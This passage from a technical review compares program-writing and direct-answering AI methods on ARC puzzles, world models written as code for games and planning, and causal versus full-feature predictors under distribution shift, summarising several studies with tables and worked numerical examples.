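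Program writing depends heavily on computation at test time. The scaled-down system could try only a few hundred programs per puzzle, compared with 20,000 in the full version, and its accuracy fell from 38% to 14%. It solved 4% of the competition's private puzzles, while direct answering solved 18%.

The two methods also succeeded on different puzzles. In the smaller experiments, each method failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. Li and colleagues repeated the training with many random starting points and found that models of the same type tended to solve the same puzzles, so the difference was not due to chance. Programs did better at counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several ideas. Direct answering did better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

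The two approaches combine naturally because only a program can be checked against the examples. The combined system uses a program if it finds one that reproduces every example, and otherwise answers directly. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong answer on the new grid, though a majority vote among the programs would correct about half of these errors.

The combination gains accuracy by giving up structure on the harder cases. When no program fits, the answer comes from a network whose reasoning a person can't inspect, so 56.75% isn't the accuracy of a fully structured system. Unlike with the side channels in concept bottlenecks, however, the user knows which answers came from a program and could decide to accept only those.

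The benefit of combining the methods may shrink as both improve. If the combined system solved every puzzle that either method could, the two methods overlap on 7.5 of the 18.8 points that programs scored in the second row (40%) and on 24 of 38 points in the fifth (64%). The true overlaps are probably somewhat smaller, because the combined system can choose a wrong program over a correct direct answer. Li and colleagues note that the two methods should in theory converge with unlimited training data.

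For a time, a top score required combining the two approaches. Another research group scored 61.9% on the validation puzzles with both of Li and colleagues' models, and 47.1% without them. People averaged 60.2%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, reports that the best entry using each approach alone scored around 40%, and that every top score came from a combination.

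### Small structured systems and large models

Some researchers say that explicit structure lets a small system beat a much larger one. *ARCANA* (July 2026) reports that a program-writing system with 48 million parameters scored 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. That is 6.5 points more than a method using Grok-4, a much larger language model. But the Grok-4 method also writes programs, so the comparison doesn't show that a structured system beats a large model answering directly. The same month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the same benchmark.

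A small model can also do well without explicit structure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that solves 45% of the original ARC puzzles. It repeatedly refines an internal state and never writes a program.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used a program search with no neural networks. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. They compare this with the top three results from the 2025 competition, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%, but those results are for private puzzles that developers couldn't study. Their stronger result combines the search with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. Together they scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard,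 compared with 24.03% for NVARC alone, so the search seems to solve some puzzles that the network misses.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *REASON* that language models combined with symbolic reasoning outperform ordinary language models of similar size and can match much larger commercial ones on mathematics, complex reasoning and question answering. However, parameter counts don't reflect the time spent on symbolic and probabilistic steps. These steps took between 35% and 64% of the running time in six systems they measured, partly because graphics processors handle such irregular calculations poorly. They designed a chip for these steps that runs 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and edge graphics processors, so much of this time may be due to current hardware rather than the explicit structure.

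### How the gap has moved

The lead on ARC has changed several times. Program search won the first competition in 2020, and by 2024 the best program-only and direct-only entries were about level. Vahdati and colleagues found that program-writing, neurosymbolic and purely neural systems all scored two to three times lower on the newer ARC-AGI-2 than on the original puzzles. The similar drop is somewhat surprising, because the new puzzles combine more rules, and Li and colleagues had found that programs were better at combining rules.

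In 2025, the most successful systems used what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops, which repeatedly improve a program or a model using feedback. One such system, which used Gemini 3 Pro to revise programs, scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $30 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The system that revised programs scored 16 points higher, but it also used a different language model and a much larger budget.

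Li and colleagues thought that better program search or more training data for direct answering would probably not be enough for ARC. They argued for representations that are neither purely neural nor purely symbolic, and suggested programs built from neural parts as one option. Large general-purpose models have since solved nearly all the original ARC puzzles without a separate symbolic component. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on those puzzles and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder notes that official ARC scores count only the model's own performance, without extra software.

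Smaller teams have caught up too. The winner's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source AI and no internet connection. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from writing programs.

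Scores on ARC-AGI-2 exceed 90%, which leaves little room to measure an accuracy gap in either direction. The difference between the two approaches has also become less clear. The Decoder reports that, on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. A person can read those equations, but nothing requires the model's answer to follow from them. When a program computes the answer, the answer has to follow from the program. Measuring how much this requirement reduces performance would take a matched comparison on current models.

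## Game and planning trials of world models written as code

Games make it easier to compare structured and unstructured systems because the true rules already exist as code. Researchers can check a world model written as code against the real game and measure how much worse a player does when it plans with that model instead of the real rules.

### How the program is written, tested and used

Lehrach and colleagues gave their language model the written rules and records of five random games. Each record lists the state, the legal moves, the chosen move and the reward at every step. The language model writes Python functions with fixed names so that a standard search program can call them. The code below shows what it might write for an invented game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The five functions follow the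 format used in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*.

```
def initial_state():
    return {"stones": 7, "player": 0}

def legal_actions(s):
    return [n for n in (1, 2) if n <= s["stones"]]

def apply_action(s, n):
    return {"stones": s["stones"] - n, "player": 1 - s["player"]}

def is_terminal(s):
    return s["stones"] == 0

def returns(s):            # the player who just moved has won
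    return [1, -1] if s["player"] == 1 else [-1, 1]
```

Suppose that in one recorded game, player 0 had three stones in front of them and took two. An automatic process turns that step into tests:

```
assert apply_action({"stones": 3, "player": 0}, 2) == {"stones": 1, "player": 1}
assert legal_actions({"stones": 1, "player": 1}) == [1]
```

If the language model had left out the condition `n <= s["stones"]`, its program would let player 1 take two stones from a pile of one. The second test would fail, and the language model would receive the error message and a request for a corrected program. Lehrach and colleagues tried making all corrections in one long conversation, and also keeping every version in a tree. In the tree, a partly random rule picks the version to revise next, favouring versions that pass many tests or have had few revisions. They used the tree for their main results because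 it lets the system return to an earlier version when a series of repairs doesn't improve the program.

Monte Carlo tree search then chooses moves by running the program. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that did well in earlier simulations until it reaches a new position. It then plays ten random games from there to the end to estimate the position's value. With four stones left, taking one soon looks better than taking two, because the opponent then has three stones and loses whatever they do. Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations before every move. In two games, they replaced random play with a function, also written by the language model, that estimates a position's value.

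Card games need one more function, because a player can't see the whole state. The language model writes this function, which guesses a sequence of events, including the deal, consistent with what the player has seen. The tests replay each guess in the program and check that it reproduces the player's observations. The program represents dice and shuffles as the moves of an extra "chance" player, so the other functions can remain deterministic.

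### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Lehrach and colleagues tested this method on ten games. Players can see the whole state in five of them: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, and new variants of tic-tac-toe and chess. Part of the state is hidden in the other five: Leduc poker (a very small form of poker), bargaining, gin rummy, and two new games called Quadranto and Hand of War. The researchers invented the four new games so that the language model could not have seen code for them in training.

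Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs and was the main opponent, choosing its own moves from the same rules and records. The program with search beat or matched Gemini in nine games and did worse only in Hand of War. It also played against the same kind of search running on the true game code. In the five fully visible games, neither player was clearly better, so planning with Gemini's version of the rules worked as well, or nearly as well, as planning with the real ones.

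Hidden information made the programs harder to write. The table gives accuracy on transitions the language model had not seen, for programs it wrote from records that revealed the hidden cards after each game.

| Game | Average calls to the language model | Transition accuracy | Accuracy of guesses about hidden events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
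| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of War | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 74.6% | 53.8% |

The program for gin rummy still had errors when the budget of 500 calls ran out. The paper's text gives its transition accuracy as 84% on the tests used for revision and 79% on new ones, but the results table gives 78% and 75%. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the errors come from the scoring, which has several stages that the language model must get right from only a few examples. The program still beat Gemini, which they attribute to Gemini being a very weak player that sometimes forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time.

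In a harder version, the records never revealed the hidden cards. The accuracy of the guesses fell to 67% for bargaining and 10% for gin rummy, but the programs still beat or matched Gemini. Accuracy on these tests therefore does not reliably predict how well a program plays.

### Programs that pass every test and still lose

A program that passes every test can also play badly, because tests based on random games may miss a rule that matters in competent play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* demonstrates this with a small board game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of those between players that use search. When the written rules omitted it, the language model produced a program that could pass every test and was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visited.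 But the planner gave no value to being ahead at the move limit, so it could trade away a winning lead.

To measure the effect, the study ran 4,800 games with a player modified by hand to make the same omission. This player scored 40.4% against one with the true rules, counting draws as half a win. Two players with the true rules scored about 49.5% against each other, so the omission lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points. The study also confirmed the loss with programs the language model wrote.

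The expected loss is the loss caused by the missing rule multiplied by the chance that the tests fail to detect the omission. If the rule affects a share r of random games and the tests come from N such games, that chance is (1 − r)^N. With r = 0.025 and five games, it is about 88%, so the expected loss is 8 points. With 100 games, the chance falls to about 8% and the expected loss to 0.7 points.

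More tests increase the chance of noticing the error but may not fix it. In the study, two versions of GPT-5.4 received many examples of the missing rule in action, but neither worked it out. Both could translate a written rule into code, so completing the rulebook was the more effective fix.

Hidden information can make the problem worse. In Beacon, a game built for the study, a faulty function for guessing the hidden state was correct in all 8,156 checks from random games, but the player using it lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four errors. This requires access to a planner that already plays well in the real environment.

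The results of Lehrach and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem than one would expect from their five random games. Their language model received the complete rules, some of the games in their final accuracy test used search, and they played the programs against search that ran on the true code. People who want a world model of a hospital or a market usually have neither complete rules nor a perfect simulator to test against.

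### How much of the advantage comes from search

In the matches against Gemini, as with the 29–1 result in Connect Four, only one side had a search procedure. Gemini could reason at length before moving, but it had to work out which moves were legal, whereas the program listed them. The nine favourable results therefore don't show how much of the advantage comes from writing the rules as code.

A fairer test would give the same search to a predictor that isn't a program. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues did something close to this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026). They used a small simulated software project in which shipping features adds technical debt, and debt causes bugs. A planner tries every sequence of actions a few steps ahead, carries out the best first action, and plans again. Its score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus the bugs,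 minus half the debt.

| Source of predictions | Steps ahead | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified program | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| True rules | 3 | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| None, simple heuristic | 0 | 5.0 | – |
| None, random actions | 0 | 3.8 | – |
| Language model's own predictions | 2 | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the program worked as well as planning with the true rules, while planning with the language model's predictions was worse than acting at random. But the language model's result of zero probably overstates the difference. When the planner couldn't parse the language model's reply, it assumed that nothing had changed, and Schwoebel and colleagues did not separate those cases from wrong predictions. The planner also looked only two steps ahead with the language model because the model was so slow, and it was a small, 7-billion-parameter model running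 on a laptop.

A better neural predictor would probably do much better. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models cites work in which trained language models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in some structured text environments. Even so, small errors compound over a long prediction, whereas a correct program stays correct however many steps it predicts. In three small worlds, the programs of Schwoebel and colleagues reproduced all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, and the small language model reproduced none. Their program also ran about 15,000 steps a second, while the language model took about three seconds per step. Code suits search because it is exact and fast, so the benefits of structure and search are partly linked.

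### Comparisons with learned models that also plan

In two small symbolic worlds, Schwoebel and colleagues also compared the program with five models, each trained on 10,000 recorded transitions. The program, which the language model wrote from the rules without any transitions, again scored 7.5. The best learned models, which stored past transitions, scored 5.7. A small neural network scored −2.6, so planning with it made performance worse. When the researchers made the quantities in the state ten times larger than in training, the program predicted every test case exactly and the learned models predicted none.

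Much of this advantage came from the written rules. In another test, where the language model had to infer the program from 1,000 transitions alone, it got 43% of the ordinary test cases right, barely ahead of a neural network's 40%. On the larger quantities, it still got 43% right, while the network got none. Code therefore helped the model extrapolate but did not make the rules much easier to find.

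A coding model with 30 billion parameters did no better, at 33%. Schwoebel and colleagues blame the data, because random actions rarely produce enough debt to reveal how debt causes bugs. When they let a system choose actions that would best distinguish 108 candidate rules, it found the right rule after an average of 11.2 transitions. Random actions took 14.7 and left two of the five cases unresolved.

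The number of interacting rules also affected the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, which fell from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. This limit is partly due to the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct program for a variant of chess.

Comparisons with larger neural world models are less evenly matched. DreamerV3 learns a neural model of its environment and trains inside it. On DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the player must find a key and open a door, Schwoebel and colleagues report that DreamerV3 needed 9,640 interactions to succeed once, while their program allowed a planner to solve the puzzle without any. But DreamerV3 had to learn the rules from images, while the program already contained them, and the researchers say the comparison isn't a contest.

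The evidence on earlier code-writing systems has a similar gap. WorldCoder writes and revises a Python model as it interacts with an environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that WorldCoder learned from fewer interactions than model-free reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error without predicting the next state. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of code from the benefit of having any world model. GIF-MCTS, described in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), searches over versions of a program for those that best explain a fixed set of recorded transitions. MuZero, which combines tree search with a learned model, would be a closer neural counterpart to Lehrach and colleagues' method, but neither they nor Schwoebel and colleagues tested it.

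### Writing the player instead of the world model

If the environment's source code is available, a language model may not need to write a world model. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave that code to a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write a program that chooses actions. The agent could test and revise its program in the environment, and the finished program ran without the language model.

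The finished programs beat the model-free baseline in 15 of 16 tasks. The table shows how many environment steps each method needed to reach a set level of performance in four of the tasks.

| Task | Model-free method | DreamerV3 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | never reached it | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| FourRooms (navigation) | never reached it | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| LunarLander, no wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
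| BipedalWalker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

These counts leave out the computation GPT-6 Astra used to read and write code. They also compare a system that begins with broad knowledge to methods that begin with almost none. The environments are public, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may include their code or descriptions of good strategies.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the source code to see how much it helped. The agent still had the task description and could test its programs. Access to the source code improved the score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. Both versions solved all four grid puzzles every time. In these tasks, most of the advantage over reinforcement learning therefore came from the coding agent's general abilities, not from reading the rules.

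The source mattered more when the agent could not test its program and had to work from recorded data. In a simulated kitchen where few of the recordings showed the whole job, the average score was 96.2 with the source and 40.9 without it. Across six instruction-following tasks, programs written from the source with no demonstrations succeeded every time, while the best of six learning methods averaged 65% with the full set of demonstrations.

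These programs are easy to inspect. In a combat game, for example, one rule makes a long-range unit retreat when an enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 units of distance, then attack again when it is safe and a target is in range. But the programs did worse than learning methods on tasks that required fine continuous control. On simulated running and walking tasks using recorded data, they averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method. On robotic hand tasks, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network trained to copy the recorded actions. On this evidence, reinforcement learning or imitation is still the better choice for such tasks.

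In *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rough equations of motion for continuous control tasks. These equations generate artificial data for training part of a neural network before reinforcement learning begins. In one set of movement tasks, this raised the average normalised score from 1.05 to 1.33 after 250,000 steps, but only from 1.78 to 1.85 after a million. The method speeds up learning but gives up the explicit structure, because the program plays no part in the final network's decisions.

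### Pixels, noise, hidden state and conversation

Most of these programs start from an already organized list of variables. If an environment supplies only images, another system has to find the objects, and even a perfect transition program can't correct that system's mistakes.

In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested world models written as code on four Atari games that combine hidden state with unpredictable events. They took the objects' positions from the emulator's memory and gave a language model a file describing each game's objects, controls and layout. They compared the program it wrote with PoE-World, which combines many small programs using learned weights, and with a language model that predicts the next state itself. All three supplied predictions to the same language-model planner. A prediction counted as correct only if it put the player on the exact pixel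 after 8 or 16 frames.

| Game | Correct predictions: language model / PoE-World / Mind-Studio | Game result: language model / PoE-World / Mind-Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2% / 0% / 49% | 5 / 5 / 5 of 8 subgoals |
| Assault | 3% / 68% / 95% | 63 / 42 / 84 |
| Alien | 0% / 48% / 50% | 3 / 0 / 3 |
| Skiing | 0% / 17% / 9% | 0 / 1 / 1 |

More accurate predictions often made no difference to the result. Across 56 comparisons with several planners, the source with more accurate predictions did better in 16, equally well in 28 and worse in 12. Each result comes from a single run, so luck probably explains some of these differences. In Assault, for example, the planner in the table scored only 21 when it could look ahead in the real game.

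Dong and colleagues also note that their program always predicts the same outcome from the same state, so it can't represent enemies that move or reappear at random. An action that looks safe in the program may therefore fail in the game.

Code can handle randomness when someone states the probabilities. Schwoebel and colleagues described a queue in which a person arrives with probability 0.3, and the accepted programs matched that rate to within 1.2 percentage points. Lehrach and colleagues' chance player handles cards and dice the same way. Inferring unknown probabilities and hidden causes from a few noisy recordings is much harder, and the results for gin rummy and Atari suggest that it remains a weakness.

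World models written as code are almost untested in open-ended social settings. Li and colleagues sort text world models by subject and form. They list executable programs for physical, digital and abstract worlds, but none for social worlds, such as a conversation with a customer. Researchers model social worlds with language models or structured records instead. It is hard to write tests for a program that simulates a customer, because a customer could reasonably reply in many ways.

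### Agents that write models of ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of earlier ARC benchmarks with short interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The main score rewards completing levels and using few actions compared with first-time human players. Leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

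Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes a Python model of each game as it plays. After every change to the model, the agent replays its past actions in it and checks that the predicted screens match the recorded ones. The agent is regularly prompted to simplify the code by replacing special cases with general rules. A separate program carries out the agent's plans, comparing each predicted screen with the real one and stopping at the first difference. The agent scored 41.3% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and 58.1% with GPT-5.5.

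Those scores don't show whether the program was necessary. Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests this by comparing four versions of a simpler agent. The first keeps notes about the game in ordinary text. The second must also maintain a working program, the third adds prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth adds a fixed format and checks against past screens. All four use the same underlying model, tools and games, so the study is one of the closest available approximations to a matched comparison for code world models, although each version played each game only once per setting.

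Requiring a program did not by itself improve the score. With GPT-5.5, the version with text notes scored higher than the version required only to maintain a program, at both levels of reasoning effort. The version with all the checks scored highest in every setting, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. Checking the program against evidence seems to matter more than having one, though the checks were tested together with templates and other tools.

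The comparison also lacks a code-free baseline, because the agent with text notes could still write and run short programs at any time. In the other versions, the agent could choose actions without consulting its world model, so the program was an optional tool rather than a structure that every decision had to pass through.

Other successful agents differ in how much structure they impose. Tycho, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, scored 100% on the public games in July 2026 for $2,986. It can call a separate builder to write an executable world model and test it against evidence. The Duck, one of three winners of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, runs a 27-billion-parameter model locally and lets it write code with little guidance. Its developers found that hand-made tools reduced performance, and they credit its gains to better base models and the ability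 to process images. The other two winners choose actions directly.

As code-writing models improve, the programs get better, but so do agents that don't have to write them. All four of Rodionov's versions improved with stronger models and more reasoning effort, and these gains were often larger than the differences between versions. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the fully checked version and the version with text notes both completed every public level. The fully checked version used less than half as many actions as people did, and the version with text notes used 41% fewer. The fully checked version still had a small lead and reached this performance with less reasoning effort. Both results are near the top of the scale, and the games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, so harder or unseen games would be needed to tell whether the remaining advantage is disappearing.

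## Tests of causal predictors when conditions change

Most of the comparisons so far tested predictors on data much like their training data. A structured predictor that trails by a few points on such data could still be better if it loses less accuracy when conditions change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example of an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture around them and then fails on a cow standing on a beach. A predictor that used only the true causes of an outcome would not depend on such shortcuts. Binkyte and colleagues call performance under such changes interventional accuracy, and argue that developers should aim for it instead of accuracy on the original data.

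### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose an outcome is a function of its direct causes plus random noise. If a predictor gives any weight to a variable that isn't a cause, a large enough change in that variable can make the predictor's error arbitrarily large. A predictor that uses the true relation between the causes and the outcome avoids this problem, so it has the lowest worst-case error over all possible changes to the features.

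*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains that this guarantee assumes the features include every direct cause and the mechanism that produces the outcome from those causes stays the same. The features themselves may change by any amount. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another predictor may do much better after a mild change.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how large the change must be. An outcome is the sum of two causes and noise, and each of two symptoms is the outcome plus its own noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new conditions, both causes and the first symptom shift by t, while the second symptom keeps its old relation to the outcome.

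A predictor that uses only the causes can't predict the noise in the outcome, so its mean squared error is always 1. Adding the stable symptom lowers the error to 1/2. Using all the variables lowers it to 1/3 in the old conditions. When conditions change, the shifted symptom moves each prediction by t/3, so the error becomes 1/3 + t²/9.

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
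|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The causes alone predict better than the full set of features only when t exceeds about 2.45 standard deviations of the noise. They never predict better than the causes combined with the stable symptom. So even after a large shift, the best predictor uses every feature that has a stable relation to the outcome, including those that are not causes.

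### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested causal predictors on 16 tasks that use tabular data, such as predicting a person's income or whether a patient will return to hospital. Each dataset covers several domains, such as US states or racial groups, so researchers can train a model on some domains and test it on a new one.

They sorted the features using published research and medical advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A larger set, the arguably causal features, adds those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. They then trained models on each set and on all the features.

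In every task, models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new ones. Accuracy dropped significantly more between domains for causal predictors in seven tasks. It dropped less for them in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model gave every patient the more common outcome.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on several of these tasks. The table gives the paper's average accuracy for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and for a simple neural network.

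| Features | XGBoost, training domains | XGBoost, new domains | Neural network, training domains | Neural network, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

For XGBoost, using only causal features lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in the training domains and 7.1 points in the new ones, although the loss should have been smaller in the new ones. The larger set did much better. With the neural network, it was half a point more accurate in new domains than using all the features.

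The strict causal sets were very small. Two tasks about intensive-care patients had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed five as causal. Such a set probably leaves out many real causes, which breaks the first assumption of the guarantee. But the larger sets didn't beat the full set either. Of the 500 random subsets per task, only a few in one task did. Algorithms designed to find causes from data rarely returned any, and methods designed to learn stable relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

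### What a predictor loses by ignoring hypertension

In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise counted as only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. Hypertension, high cholesterol and heart disease counted as effects of diabetes, so they were in neither the causal nor the arguably causal set.

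An example with invented numbers shows why using only causes can reduce accuracy. Take a group of people whose known causes put their risk of diabetes at 35%. Suppose 70% of those with diabetes have hypertension, compared with 30% of those without it. A predictor that uses only the causes answers "no" for everyone in the group and is right 65% of the time. But the risk of diabetes is 56% among people with hypertension and 19% among the rest. A predictor that answers "yes" for people with hypertension and "no" for everyone else is right 70% of the time.

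Those five points carry over to a new domain if hypertension is as common there as in the original domain, both among people with diabetes and among people without it. They disappear if the rate among people without diabetes rises from 30% to about 38% and nothing else changes. In the real data, such changes seem to have been too small to cancel the benefit. Nastl and Hardt identified effects of the outcome in five tasks, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five. Dropping a feature discards information, as does the restriction in Hwang and colleagues' theorem, and here it brought no offsetting gain in the new domains.

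### Why the causal features were unstable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tests did not meet the theory's assumptions. They examined three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full predictors. For several features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race in the income task and age in the public health insurance task, the relation to the outcome changed considerably between domains. For many non-causal features, it barely changed.

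Machlanski and colleagues suggest that some labels were wrong or that the data left out a common cause. Barboza and colleagues give an example of an omitted common cause, severe disease, which makes patients more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that treatment raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 70% to 90% in mild ones, and that doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. At a hospital where half the patients have severe disease, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated patients. At a hospital where only a tenth have severe disease, the figures are 78% and 69%. The treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 points for both groups of patients, but a predictor that can't observe severity would associate treatment with lower recovery at the first hospital and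 higher recovery at the second.

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden common causes explain Nastl and Hardt's results. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A non-causal feature that reflects those policies can partly stand in for them, which helps the predictor in a new state.

*When Shifts Happen* tests this by examining cases where adding features improved accuracy. Its sign-consistency score is the share of those cases in which a given quantity moved in the direction that should help, according to the paper's theory. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, XGBoost scored 0.89 on two quantities: how much the features reveal about the outcome within each domain, which should rise, and how much the domain still reveals about the outcome once the features are known, which should fall.

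This only weakly supports their explanation. Extra features can't reduce the information available within a domain, so the first quantity would tend to rise even if the explanation were wrong. Their estimates of the second quantity exceed one bit in seven of eight datasets, although a yes-or-no outcome can't contain more than one bit.

Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. A developer who wants to rely on the theory's guarantee would therefore need evidence that the assumptions hold for the task.

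### When a non-causal relation reverses

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor performs better. They generated the outcome as y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the cause, r is a set of non-causal features, and s controls the relation between r and y. The equation is better read as a description of the correlation than as a mechanism, which would make r a cause too. They set s to 1 in training and to either 1 or −1 in testing.

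In a small version with one non-causal feature, a and b are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The full predictor learns to output x + r, and the causal predictor learns to output x. If x is 2 and r is 1, they predict 3 and 2. The average outcome for those values is 3 in training but 1 after the reversal, so the full predictor is then off by 2 and the causal predictor by 1.

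Over all inputs, the full predictor's mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)², and the causal predictor's is 1 + s².

| Value of s in testing | Full predictor | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

In this setting, the causal predictor performs better once the other relation falls below half its original strength, so that relation doesn't have to reverse fully.

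On real data, methods designed for new domains may need a more extreme change in conditions to beat ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes tests of such methods on clinical data with artificial correlations added. They clearly beat ordinary training only when the artificial correlation was extremely strong and then flipped in testing. Ordinary training did worse than chance in those cases, but the methods designed for new domains still did much worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

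### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues created a similar reversal by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. For testing, they reassigned the backgrounds, so robins might all appear on grassy plains.

The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the three concept bottlenecks. The jointly trained bottleneck was 14.5 points more accurate than the standard network here, although it was 2.4 points less accurate on the ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. Red wings appear against many backgrounds in the training photographs, so the background is a poor guide to the concept "red wing" even when it identifies the species perfectly.

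The bottlenecks still misclassified almost half the birds, and their concept errors were about 7%, roughly double the usual rate. Koh and colleagues also warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and the type of change. The concepts, such as wing colour, are effects of a bird's species rather than causes of it, and they helped because they stay the same wherever the bird is.

A bottleneck with the wrong concepts loses this advantage. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a test on waterbirds and landbirds. Models that had background concepts relied on them, and retraining with only bird concepts raised accuracy on the hardest groups of images by 6 to 13 points.

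Side channels may also be a weakness when images change. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images move the concept vectors of CEM, the embedding model that matched an end-to-end network on CUB, outside their usual range. Correcting the concepts by hand doesn't fully bring them back. This finding comes from inspecting two-dimensional plots, so it doesn't show how much the problem lowers accuracy.

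### Which changes repay the cost

Whether a causal predictor is worth its lower accuracy depends on which part of the process changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lung cancer screening. If doctors screen more people, they find cancers earlier, before patients lose much weight. Weight loss then becomes a less reliable sign of cancer, but smoking still causes the disease in the same way. In the table, the causal predictor uses only the observed direct causes, and the full predictor also uses effects and other correlated features.

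| What changes | Example | Causal predictor | Full predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the causes are | An older population | Reliable if it has all the causes | Also reliable, and usually more accurate |
| How the outcome produces its effects | Earlier diagnosis, less weight loss | Reliable if it has all the causes | Worse if the change is large |
| A hidden common cause | More patients with severe disease | May fail | May fail, but other features can stand in for the hidden cause |
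| How the causes produce the outcome | Patients become resistant to a drug | May fail | May fail |

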